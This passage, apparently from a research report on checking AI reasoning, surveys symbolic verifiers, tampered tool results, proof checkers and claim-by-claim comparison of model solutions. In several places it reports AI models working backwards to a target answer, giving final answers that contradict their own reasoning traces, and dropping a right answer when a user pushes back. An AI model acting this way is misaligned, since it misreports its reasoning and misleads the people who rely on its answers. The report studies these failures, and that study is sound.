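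On the hardest problems, the verifier did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single attempt was right 29.3% of the time, a majority vote 36.4% and the SymPy verifier 54.5%. But there were only 11 such problems, of which the verifier solved six and the vote four. On the 14 problems one level down, the verifier solved ten and the vote eleven. The verifier's largest lead over the vote was at that same level with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it solved eight problems and the vote five.

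Adding up the results for all three models gives a steadier picture. Together they made 86 attempts to select an answer, since each model faced two or three levels of difficulty:

| How the answer was selected | Problems solved, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| The model judges each solution as a whole | 27 |
| Majority vote | 42 |
| SymPy verifier | 48 |
| Perfect selection from the 50 solutions | 60 |

The verifier did much better than the model's unaided judgment and somewhat better than the vote. SymPy may not account for all of the improvement, because the verifier also made the model go through each solution in steps, and Gao and colleagues did not test a step-by-step check without SymPy.

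The paper says the verifier was measured against manual grading, but the accompanying discussion gives no accuracy figure. It reports that the verifier wrote a script for 83% of steps and judged 88% of steps correct, but neither figure shows how often the verifier was right. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) does compare a simpler grader, GPT-4o without SymPy, with human graders. GPT-4o graded reasonably well on the two easiest levels but was unreliable on the two hardest.

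Two worked examples give some idea of the verifier's quality. In one, a cosmology problem, the verifier used SymPy to recalculate an integral symbolically and found that the solution contained an extra factor of σ, the standard deviation.

The second example, about particle production in an expanding universe, is less convincing. The verifier concluded that a formula lacked a factor in its denominator, but its script didn't calculate the integral. The model had worked it out beforehand and typed in the result, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Simplifying that result by hand gives the solution's original formula, without the supposedly missing factor. The solution was wrong overall, so the verdict was right, but the script doesn't support the reason given. A script that imports SymPy may only repeat what the model worked out itself, so anyone relying on one should check that the script did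 the calculation.

### When the tool returns a false result

Everything so far assumes that the solver receives what the machine computed. Bugs, outdated data or tampering can break this assumption. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, October 2026) tested what happens then. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 mathematics problems using calculation tools. In half of the trials, a hidden program was set to replace one tool result with a plausible false one. For instance, when asked for the solutions of x² − 11x + 24 = 0, the tool returned only 8 and left out 3.

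With no instruction to verify, Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% with working tools to 72.4% when a tool returned a false result, and Sonnet's fell from 100% to 81.5%. The researchers compared this with three safeguards. One required the model to reconsider its work before submitting a final answer. Another let it consult a fresh copy of itself, which saw the problem and the disputed result but not the reasoning. The third let it request a structural check, which tests a result by a different operation, such as substituting a solution back into the equation.

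These are the combined results for both models in trials with a false result:

| Safeguard | Right answers | Trials with some kind of check | Right after a check | Right without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 of 56 | – | – | – |
| Required reconsideration | 55 of 55 | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh copy | 43 of 54 | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional structural check | 45 of 55 | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

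A check here means the model repeated the calculation, tried another method or called the verifier. A model may check without having noticed a problem, and some models corrected the answer without comment, so there is no exact count of how often they noticed one.

The optional safeguards barely improved on having none, mainly because the models seldom used them. They consulted the fresh copy in 7 of 54 trials, and the final answer was right in all 7. They requested the structural check in 19 of 55 trials, and the final answer was right in 18 of those. Because the models may have asked for help mostly when the result already looked wrong, we can't tell from this experiment whether a fresh copy or a structural check is the better verifier. A fairer test would require the model to use each one every time.

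Required reconsideration worked perfectly, but the conditions were favorable. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and only one result per trial was false. In 11 of the 55 trials, the model repeated the same request and received the true value, whereas a tool with a permanent fault would have returned the false value again. Models also solved the problem in all 81 graded cases when they started over after noticing the false result, but the same caveats apply.

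The check should be compulsory in an independent re-solve. The re-solve should also use a different tool where possible, because two solvers that call the same faulty calculator may agree on a wrong answer even if neither has seen the other's work.

### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are the strictest form of the symbolic route. The solver writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker checks whether every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it seems.

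If the proof passes the checker, the theorem as stated is settled, and a second opinion adds almost nothing. The checker could in principle have a bug, or the proof could depend on an extra, unproved assumption. But people can run a second checker and list the assumptions a proof uses, so these risks are small compared with those of a prose argument.

The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended. Its definitions may be wrong, as in the dice theorem about rolls that begin with a six, or its assumptions may contradict each other. If an encoding accidentally requires a die to show both six and a number below six, no roll satisfies it, and the checker will accept any claim about all such rolls. A simple precaution is to prove that at least one case meets the assumptions. Testing the definitions on small examples with known answers also helps.

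A second checked proof can still be useful, as a case from complexity theory illustrates. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come with versions that Lean can check. Roughly, VP contains the families of polynomials that we can compute with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains all of these, as well as the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but has only plus signs.

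Neither proof needs the other to confirm it, but having two separate encodings lets readers compare how each one defines "manageable" and which number system it uses. A formal claim that the permanent is hard would be false in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. If the two statements are equivalent, an error in only one of them is unlikely, although both could still reflect the same misunderstanding.

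### Questions that are hard to encode

Some questions are precise but don't suit the available tools. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues found that SymPy was a poor fit for geometric proofs, arguments by induction or contradiction, and some counting arguments. A proof checker can handle these, but as Cui and colleagues point out, it often needs a library of definitions for the subject. In physics, Gao and colleagues could check ordinary algebra and integrals, but they could only partly check approximations and couldn't check general tensor calculations or path integrals. Their verifier sometimes marked correct steps as wrong because it couldn't check them. A "not evaluable" result should count as no evidence, as it does in Elimelech and colleagues' system.

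Other questions depend on facts or judgment. A machine can derive a diagnosis from a list of medical rules, but it can't check whether the rules are true or whether a patient's description of pain matches one of them. In a murder mystery, a solver can encode who was in the house, but the strength of a motive is open to interpretation. The hard part of such questions is mostly writing the encoding, so exact calculation adds little.

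Ambiguous questions, however, can have several good encodings. The answer to the dice puzzle, for example, depends on how we learned of the six. Suppose a friend rolls two dice, picks one at random and tells us that it shows a six. The chance of a double six is then 1/6, since the other die can show any number. If the friend instead looks at both dice and answers yes when we ask whether there is at least one six, the chance is 1/11. A program for each version would be correct. Comparing the two would show exactly which assumption differs, but only the person who asked the question can say which version they meant.

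## How are intermediate claims compared before final answers?

Solutions A and B give different answers, 1/12 and 1/11, but the answers don't show where the reasoning diverges. We can compare the solutions' intermediate claims to find the one that differs, and re-solve only that claim.

### The dice dispute, claim by claim

Suppose Solution A runs like this. Two dice have 36 equally likely outcomes. Each die shows a six in 6 of them, so 12 outcomes contain a six. One of those 12 is a double six, so the chance is 1/12.

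Solution B also starts with 36 outcomes. Neither die shows a six in 5 × 5 = 25 of them, so 36 − 25 = 11 outcomes contain a six. One is a double six, so the chance is 1/11.

The comparison goes as follows.

1. Extract the intermediate claims.
2. Put the claims in a common form, here a quantity and its value. "So 12 outcomes contain a six" becomes "outcomes with at least one six: 12".
3. Match the claims that concern the same quantity.
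4. Mark each claim as agreed, contested or unmatched.
5. Find the first contested claim, meaning one that doesn't depend on any other contested claim.
6. Re-solve that claim blind.

| Quantity | Solution A | Solution B | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 36 | 36 | Agreed |
| Outcomes where the first die is a six | 6 | – | Unmatched |
| Outcomes where the second die is a six | 6 | – | Unmatched |
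| Outcomes with no six | – | 25 | Unmatched |
| Outcomes with at least one six | 12 | 11 | Contested, first |
| Outcomes with two sixes | 1 | 1 | Agreed |
| Chance of a double six | 1/12 | 1/11 | Contested, follows from the count |

The new solver gets a much smaller question than the original problem: "List the outcomes of two dice in which at least one die shows a six. How many are there?" It isn't shown either solution's count, 12 or 11. It lists 6-1, 6-2, 6-3, 6-4, 6-5, 6-6, 1-6, 2-6, 3-6, 4-6 and 5-6, which makes 11. Solution A got 12 because it counted the double six twice. The two solutions agree on everything else that the answer depends on, so correcting this count changes Solution A's answer from 1/12 to 1/11.

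The contested count is easier to re-solve reliably than the whole puzzle, but re-solving it doesn't check the claims both solutions share, which may still be wrong. Here, both assume we know only that at least one die shows a six. If a friend picked one die at random and reported that it showed a six, that assumption would be wrong, and re-solving the count would not reveal the error.

The first contested claim may not be the one that produced the wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), in which people mark errors in models' solutions, gives an example. In one problem, a body falls from height R, but the solution uses 2R from step 2 onward. A separate mistake in step 7, about a relative displacement, determines the final number. The annotators mark step 2 because they look for the earliest false step, not the most damaging one. Someone settling a dispute should therefore correct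 the first contested claim, work out what follows from it, and see whether the answers still differ. If they do, there is another contested claim later in the solutions.

### Extracting and matching claims

Two dice solutions are short enough to compare by hand, but a trace may run to hundreds of steps, so researchers use a model to extract the claims. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a typical format, in which the model records each step's claim, its type (assumption, deduction, computation or conclusion) and the labels of the earlier facts and steps it relies on. These labels make it possible to find the first contested claim, since they show that 1/12 in the dice example depends on the count of 12.

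Parulekar and colleagues extract claims in a similar way for Reasoning Consensus, their method of weighing answers by the steps that blind solutions share. The extracting model writes each step as one sentence that makes sense by itself, replacing a phrase like "option B" with the option's content. Software then turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups sentences with similar embeddings. It merges two groups only if the average similarity between their members is at least 0.55 (identical sentences score 1). Finally, a model checks each group and splits it if the sentences make different claims.

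For this check, the model is strictly instructed to treat two statements as different claims if they contain different numbers, if one negates the other, or if one is a general rule and the other applies it to a single case. This matters because "12 outcomes contain a six" and "11 outcomes contain a six" have almost the same wording and would probably be put in the same group. When Parulekar and colleagues left out the model's check, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below the 68.9% of a simple majority vote in the same run. Having the model compare sentences pair by pair was no more accurate than checking groups, and it took 1,247 calls per question instead of about 17.

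Eighteen graduate students checked samples of the output and judged 64% of the extracted steps fully supported by the original text, 32% partly supported and 3% unsupported. They agreed with 83% of the merges and 98% of the decisions to keep two claims apart. So the system more often errs by joining claims that people consider different. This is the worse error for settling disputes, because a wrong merge can hide a contested claim, while a missed merge only makes an agreed claim look unmatched.

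This kind of matching separates "same" from "different", but identifying a dispute also requires checking whether different claims can both be true. For example, "11 outcomes contain a six" is compatible with "25 outcomes contain no six", so that pair is not a contested claim. It becomes contested when paired with "12 outcomes contain a six", because the two can't both be true.

### Claims that appear in only one solution

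A claim that is missing from the other solution is not suspicious for that reason alone. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that most reasoning problems can be solved in many ways. A solver who takes a different route will establish different intermediate claims. For example, Solution A doesn't include the number of outcomes without a six because its method doesn't require it.

Two correct solutions can have few intermediate claims in common. One physics question in the experiments by Parulekar and colleagues asked for the probability that a measurement gives zero. Four traces scaled the quantum state to length one, took its inner product with another vector and squared the result. Four others left the state unscaled and divided one squared length by another, 2/6. Both groups got 1/3, but almost none of their intermediate claims matched. This is normal, since correct solutions from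 different models had less than a third of their steps in common. If we counted unmatched claims as disagreements, we would find one in nearly every pair of correct solutions.

Comparing solutions gives no evidence about whether an unmatched claim is correct. Sometimes a short deduction makes the claim comparable. If Solution B had stopped at "25 outcomes have no six", we could subtract 25 from the agreed total of 36 and compare the result, 11, with Solution A's 12. Otherwise, a new solver or a symbolic method needs to check the claim separately.

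### Weighing steps by how many solutions contain them

With more than two solutions, one can count how many contain each step. Reasoning Consensus bases its decision on these counts. Its main experiment used twelve traces per question. After extracting and matching the steps, the method gives each one a weight between 0 and 1.

A fact that rests on nothing else has a weight equal to the share of traces that state it. For any other step, the formula is:

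weight of a step = share of traces that contain it × average weight of its premises

Different traces may support the same step with different premises. The method then uses whichever set of premises has the highest average weight.

Suppose a step rests on two facts, one found in 10 of the 12 traces and the other in 8.

1. The facts weigh 10/12 and 8/12, and their average is 9/12, or 0.75.
2. The step itself appears in 6 of the 12 traces, a share of 0.5.
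3. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

If some traces justify the same step by other premises with an average weight of 0.6, the step's weight doesn't change, because 0.75 is higher. The calculation continues up to the final answers, and the answer with the highest weight wins. Each stage multiplies the weight by another share, so a long argument could lose to a short one just because it has more stages. In practice, competing answers differed in depth by only 0.2 stages on average.

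The gain over simply counting votes was only 0.4 points. A breakdown by how close the vote was shows where it came from:

| Lead of the most popular answer | Share of questions | Majority vote right | Reasoning Consensus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tie) | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Less than 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25 to 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50 points or more, not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
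| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

The method's entire lead comes from ties, where it got about 22 more right than random tie-breaking did. Its net gain over all 4,857 attempts (1,619 questions, three runs each) was 19. The 95% interval for the gain on ties is 0.4 to 16.9 points, so even this gain could be tiny.

Reasoning Consensus rarely overturns a clear majority because an answer's share of the votes is part of its weight. With a split of 8 to 4, the minority's reasoning needs twice the support of the majority's to win. A wrong majority can therefore win, as happened on one tax question. The statute covers a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister, and the question was whether Alice is related to Bob in this way. Eight traces reached the answer no by treating Alice as the taxpayer. The other four correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother. Four traces contained the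 minority's decisive step and three contained the majority's, but the majority's answer won. Someone reading the graph could have asked a new solver about that one relationship, which Reasoning Consensus doesn't do.

Comparing shared steps helped most in law, science and medicine, where correct solutions tend to cite the same rules and facts. On those questions, the method was right when the majority vote was wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. On the MuSR story puzzles, the method did no better than voting. Traces for those puzzles shared only 18–26% of their steps, compared with 35% on the tax questions, so there was less agreement to measure.

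On FOLIO, a logic test where each conclusion is true, false or uncertain, the method scored 84.4%, compared with 85.4% for the vote. When the right answer was "uncertain", the method made nine correct votes wrong and corrected one wrong vote. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to argue that a conclusion can't be decided, and that these arguments rarely merge, while proofs that a conclusion is true tend to follow the same few steps. A right answer with several different justifications therefore loses to a wrong answer with one popular justification. A re-solve should instead give more weight to solutions reached by different routes than to repetitions of one argument.

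A step can have a high weight and still be false. In one medical case, a birth defect was a gastroschisis, but six traces contained the claim that it was an omphalocele, a different defect of the abdominal wall. The false step was therefore well supported in the graph, even though the final answer was right.

The method also depends heavily on the model that extracts and matches the steps. Replacing the usual 27-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 68.3%, slightly below majority voting. The method uses 4.1 times as many tokens as majority voting.

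If accuracy is about the same, the remaining reason to build such a graph is to help people see where solutions differ. The eighteen students each examined six questions, two as a graph, two as a set of twelve traces with a vote count, and two as a transcript of models debating. They had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer and the step where the answers diverged. They were no more accurate with the graph than with the traces (82% for both), and were right 79% of the time with the debate. The graph took a median of 3.4 minutes per question, against 5.1 for the traces and 4.4 for the debate, though the saving over the traces could be chance (p = 0.06). The students found the graph less effort than the traces (p = 0.015), and 14 of the 18 preferred it.

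### Steps that correct solutions have in common

Counting how often steps appear across all solutions picks up common mistakes along with correct steps. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this by using only solutions with the right final answer. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from five models and kept a problem if at least three solutions were correct. GPT-5.2 then identified recurring intermediate results, which they call consensus nodes. They dropped nodes that only restate the problem and favored those with numbers or formulas. The collection covers 5,577 problems, with an average of 6.8 nodes each.

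For the dice, the nodes would probably be "36 outcomes" and "11 outcomes with at least one six". We can then score a new solution by its coverage, the share of nodes it contains. Solution A would cover one of the two nodes, and Solution B would cover both.

If correct answers depend on these nodes, correct solutions should have higher coverage than wrong ones. Yan and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution has higher coverage than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

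| Model | Right answers | Average coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 93.3% | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 86.3% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.0% | 73.6% | 63.0% |

The separation is modest, and it is weakest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only one of the four models not used to make the benchmark. That model was right as often as GPT-5.2 but covered far fewer nodes. GPT-5.2 both supplied solutions and chose the nodes, so coverage may partly measure how closely a solution follows GPT-5.2's approach. The matching software also misses results that a solution expresses differently or leaves unstated, because it only standardizes the notation and looks for the formula in the text.

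The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of about 96% for all four models. This is only slightly above what a useless score would get, which is the share of right answers, 92–95% here.

When people picked the key steps themselves, they agreed with the automatic choice 62.2% of the time. The automatic nodes included 90.5% of the steps people chose, so most of the disagreement came from extra nodes that people hadn't picked.

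Yan and colleagues designed the nodes to reward models for partial progress during training, where the right answers are known. In a live dispute the right answer is unknown, so nobody can say which solutions to draw the nodes from. The method is more useful for questions that recur with small changes, because people can use nodes from solved versions to choose which claims to compare first.

### Rebuilding a solution from shared steps

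Shared steps can also be used to write a new solution instead of choosing an answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, sample five traces from one model and delete steps whose vocabulary is unusual for the group. A model then links the remaining steps into a graph. They drop links with too little support across the five traces, and the model writes a new solution step by step, following the graph's order.

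This method gave the best accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and test, compared with twelve other methods. For example, GPT-5.4-nano solved 63.2% of a set of olympiad problems with it, 57.6% with self-consistency, and 44.1% with a single ordinary trace.

Much of that improvement apparently comes from writing the solution again step by step from an outline, and most of it doesn't seem to depend on agreement between traces. When Ling and colleagues ran the method on one trace instead of five, with no other traces to compare, it still solved 58.1% of the same olympiad problems, compared with 60.6% for the full method in that run. The largest loss in any of the eight settings was 6.1 points, and in one setting a single trace did slightly better than five.

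The paper acknowledges that consensus can amplify an error that many traces share. If three of five traces give 12 as the number of outcomes with a six, the rebuilt solution will probably give 12 too, and it will look tidier than any of the originals. The disagreement between traces may be a reason to check the two counts blind, but a method that keeps only what the traces have in common discards that disagreement.

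### Concentrating on the steps that differ

In *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reviewers briefly check the steps that the proposed solutions share and put most of their effort into the steps that differ. In the recursive version, eight reviewers write solutions in each round, and these become the proposals for the next round. This continues until all eight give the same answer or the budget runs out.

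These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B reviewing its own proposals:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 74.3% | 74.1% | – |
| One round of review | 88.1% | 87.2% | 50 |
| Repeated rounds until unanimous | 93.3% | 92.0% | about 36 |

This model did much worse in the Princeton experiments when it was given a wrong draft. Here it was given 25 proposals, and about three-quarters of all proposals were right, so it had plenty of correct ones to work from. When some of the proposals came from weaker models, one round of review brought it only to 84.0% and 80.1%.

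The gains are large, but we can't attribute them to the focus on divergent steps, because reviewers in every experiment received the same instruction to look for those steps. A fair test would give other reviewers the same proposals and ask them only to write the best solution they can.

For example, one problem from the 2024 AIME asks for the number of ways to place white and black chips on a 5-by-5 grid so that every row and every column has chips of only one color, and no further chip can be added. Two of four reviewers reasoned that each of the five rows and five columns can be either white or black, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The other two got 13,806 and 122.

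In the second round, two reviewers saw why 1,024 was wrong. If all the rows are white, a black column would have to stay empty, but a white chip could then be added to it. So the rows and columns must use the same set of colors. One arrangement is all white, one is all black, and 30 × 30 = 900 have both colors among the rows and both among the columns. The total is 902, which is correct, and all four reviewers agreed on it in the third round.

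The correct answer, 902, had already appeared in the first round, although Wen and colleagues present it as emerging from wrong answers only. The reviewer who answered 13,806 had correctly calculated 902 as the number of cases with no empty row or column, then added cases that the rules don't allow. Another reviewer, who answered 1,024, mentioned 902 as one of the proposed counts and rejected it, so at least one of the original proposals was probably right. Comparing only final answers would have discarded the useful calculation of 902 along with the wrong answer of 13,806.

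Reviewers in this system see everything, whereas the verifier in *Solver Agent*, a physics system, checks single steps separately. The physics system keeps a ledger in which every assumption, derivation and computation is a separate entry that lists the entries it relies on. When the main solver considers a step pivotal, it sends the verifier that entry and the entries it lists. The verifier first restates the claim in its own words and checks whether the listed entries support it. It then tries to derive the claim again or tests special cases.

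If the verifier rejects the claim, the main solver must add a corrected entry and redo all the work that depended on the old one. The rejected entry stays in the ledger. A second verifier later reads the whole ledger, working back from the answer to the problem statement. The system withholds the answer until this verifier accepts it.

This comes close to re-solving a contested claim, but the verifier sees the claimed result, so its derivation isn't blind. The solver also decides which steps are pivotal, and it may not select the step where it went wrong. A second, independent solution would help find that step, because a disagreement between the two solutions can point to a step that neither solver flagged. The system's developers don't treat a verifier's acceptance of a step as proof that the step is correct, since the verifiers are language models too.

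### What comparing claims first adds

The main benefit of comparing intermediate claims is finding the error, and knowing the correct final answer helps little with that. Ling and colleagues had four models search worked solutions for faulty steps, with and without the correct final answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and had a negligible effect in the twelfth. So a model that knows the answer to the dice problem is 1/11 may be no better at spotting that Solution A counted the double six twice.

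Comparing claims can also expose accidental agreement. If two dice are rolled and at least one shows a six, the probability that both do is 1/11. Someone might reach that answer by arguing that the dice have 12 faces, the known six uses up one, and one of the other 11 is a six. This argument counts faces instead of outcomes, and it fails with three dice. Different misconceptions can also lead to the same wrong answer, and *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) deliberately generates such misconceptions.

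It is less clear whether the claims need to be compared before the answers. If the final answers differ, we will compare the claims anyway, and we should find the same contested claim in either order. The order makes a difference if the answers agree, since someone who checks the answers first may not go on to compare the claims. It could also matter if knowing the answers influences how the claims are matched, for example if a model is more willing to accept a step that leads to the popular answer.

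None of these experiments changes only the order. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* tests whether it helps to judge solutions where they diverge. They arrange the solutions as a tree, with shared opening steps as the trunk. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the steps so far and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch.

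The auditor was tested on the output of four systems in which small models work together. Averaged over the four systems and four benchmarks, it was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a majority vote and 55.8% for a model that judged the solutions without the tree. On questions where the majority was wrong but at least one model had the right answer, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on a set of grade-school problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems.

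This is fairly good evidence for comparing solutions locally, but other differences between the methods could explain part of the gain. Yang and colleagues also developed training to make the auditor less inclined to follow the majority. If several branches survive with different answers, the auditor may re-solve the original problem itself and pick the branch that matches its answer. At a fork, it also sees the competing branches and how many solutions took each one, so its judgment isn't blind.

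## If the answers agree, is the first explanation confirmed?

Suppose a new solver works on the dice puzzle without seeing Solution B and also gets 1/11. The match makes 1/11 more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how often the two solvers make the same mistakes. The match is weaker evidence that Solution B's argument is valid, and almost no evidence about whether the model used that argument to reach its answer.

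| Question | What a matching answer adds | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Good evidence if the solvers rarely share errors | Solvers with different weaknesses, or an exact computation |
| Is the written argument valid? | Some evidence, if the intermediate claims match too | Checking each step and re-solving contested claims |
| Did this argument lead the model to its answer? | Almost nothing | Changing the question or the trace and running the same model again |

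### Two errors that cancel

Another solution, Solution C, adds 6 outcomes for each die and gets 12, as Solution A does. It then removes the double six, on the grounds that we shouldn't count the event in question among the outcomes we compare it with. That leaves 11, so it gives a chance of 1/11.

Both steps are wrong. The first repeats Solution A's double counting, which makes the total one too high. The second leaves out the outcome in question, which makes the total one too low, because a probability is a share of all possible outcomes. The first mistake alone would give 1/12 and the second alone would give 1/10, but together they cancel out and give the right answer.

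Comparing the intermediate claims reveals the problem because Solution C has 12 outcomes with a six and Solution B has 11. But if Solution C had said only "there are 11 outcomes to consider, and one is a double six", its claims would have matched too. Matching claims therefore support the values without supporting the reasons behind them.

We can test the reasoning by applying it to another problem. If someone rolls three dice and at least one shows a six, Solution C's method gives 36 + 36 + 36 − 1 = 107 possible outcomes, and so a 1/107 chance that all three are sixes. The correct count is 216 − 125 = 91, so the chance is 1/91.

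### How often right answers have faulty reasoning

Faulty reasoning behind right answers seems to be common in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 traces and reports results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of each model's right answers came with reasoning that scored below the paper's threshold for soundness. The model with the highest rate may simply have written more and so had more chances to make a mistake.

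However, an error in a trace doesn't always make the argument faulty. *GRACE* (2026), which studies how models reason about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. In some, the model relied on a remembered fact that happened to give the expected answer. In others, it corrected an earlier mistake, so the argument may be sound without the abandoned steps.

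A right answer may also come with no real argument. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 80 right answers to counting questions that exceeded the models' estimated capacity. In 30 of them, the trace contained no actual enumeration.

The most extreme figures come from older models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems. When OpenAI's o1 got the right final answer, its solution was fully correct only 12.5% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's never was. Models have since written long proofs that pass a proof checker, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

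### When to replace an explanation

Two different arguments for the same answer can both be valid. Solution B subtracts the 25 outcomes without a six from 36. Another solver could count five outcomes with a six only on the first die, five with a six only on the second, and one with sixes on both. Neither argument is a reason to reject the other, so we might keep both or only the clearer one.

According to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP share some ideas but differ at some key steps. Since a computer can check both proofs, these differences don't count against either one.

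If one argument is valid and the other is faulty, the faulty one contains a false claim or a step that doesn't follow. Sometimes the two arguments disagree on that claim, as when Solution C has 12 and Solution B has 11. If a blind re-solve of the claim contradicts the old explanation, and the new explanation holds up on the same point, the new one should replace the old one even though the answer stays the same.

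The new explanation should come from a solver that worked on the problem, not from a model that was asked to justify 1/11. A model that knows the target may work backwards from it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* asked models to reconstruct the reasoning behind students' wrong answers. In one case, the model correctly got 18, then changed the calculation for no good reason to reach the target of 36. A model could just as easily change its reasoning without good cause to reach a right answer.

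The old trace should be kept even when a new explanation replaces the one it gave. Anyone investigating how the first model reached 1/11 will need that trace, because the new explanation only shows why the answer is right.

### Graders agree more on answers than on reasons

To replace an explanation, someone has to judge what is wrong with it. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (November 2026), Beesetty tested how consistently graders make this judgment. Twelve models answered school-level word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable results. The problems were variations on only eight basic structures. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was right and quoted evidence for several types of failure.

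The main type of failure was "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. Another was "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are right but a later error makes the rest wrong. Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one type, and the system assigned whichever type it tested for first. Depending on the order of the tests, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures.

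Beesetty then had native speakers of all eleven languages judge 179 of the transcripts, and had two other models judge the same ones. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, the native speakers and the inspector agreed about Collapse on 50.7% of 142 wrong answers, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance. Kappa is therefore 5.0 / 54.3, or about 0.09.

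| Grader compared with the inspector | Kappa: is the answer right? | Kappa: is it Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

A second round with different native speakers suggests that reasons are not too vague to grade, despite the result above. On the 121 transcripts where both groups gave a definite verdict, the groups agreed at a kappa of 0.659. When Sonnet 5 received the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Those instructions had a narrower definition of Collapse, an example, and one yes-or-no question instead of a request for evidence of every type of failure.

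So graders can agree about a reason if the question is specific enough. The two groups of people may have agreed partly because they saw the same example, and the study tested only one type of failure in grade-school mathematics. Still, the study supports asking a grader a narrow question about one contested claim rather than asking in general terms what went wrong.

The disagreement also led Beesetty to a faulty test question. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the official answer is that 801 of 900 puppies, or 89%, have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots, so the text supported only 99 of 900, or 11%. No model got the official answer in either language. The inspector recorded Collapse in 27 of 32 transcripts, while the two groups of people recorded it in 4 and 8. One reviewer pointed out, unprompted, that the question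 didn't mention spots.

The faulty question accounted for much of the inspector's apparent harshness. The inspector recorded Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of people overall, but only 1.17 times as often outside the round that contained that question. In this case, the models' reasoning was often valid for the question they received, which checking their answers against a key alone would not have shown.

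### Does the answer follow from the trace?

A simpler check is whether a trace leads to the answer that comes with it. Santano (2026) built a scanner for this in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The scanner looks for six kinds of mismatch, including missing reasoning, reasoning too thin to support the answer, and a conclusion that contradicts the answer. It doesn't check whether the answer is right.

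Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, many of them edited to contain a mismatch. Its overall precision was 96% and its overall recall was 71%, so its flags were usually correct but it missed many cases. It correctly labelled none of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself.

When Santano applied it to three models' transcripts from AI safety tests, the share with a mismatch ranged from 0% to 26%, though the zeros came from a test with only one transcript per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about when in its development it would have seen a given text. In one case, the reasoning ended by favoring "testing / evaluation", but the model answered "pretraining". On open-ended moral questions, its rate was only 1%.

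Most of the flags were for thin or missing reasoning. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, so a trace may look thin because the summary left reasoning out. The scanner also goes through an ordered list of mismatch types and assigns the first one that fits, so the share of each type could depend on the order, as it did in Beesetty's study.

The trace can also be right when the answer is wrong. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had models answer questions and then challenged them eight times without new evidence. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 67 conversations. At the first switch, its trace still ended with the right answer in about half of these (50.7%). When the user asked "Are you sure?" about one anatomy question, the trace reached the correct option C again, but the model answered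 D.

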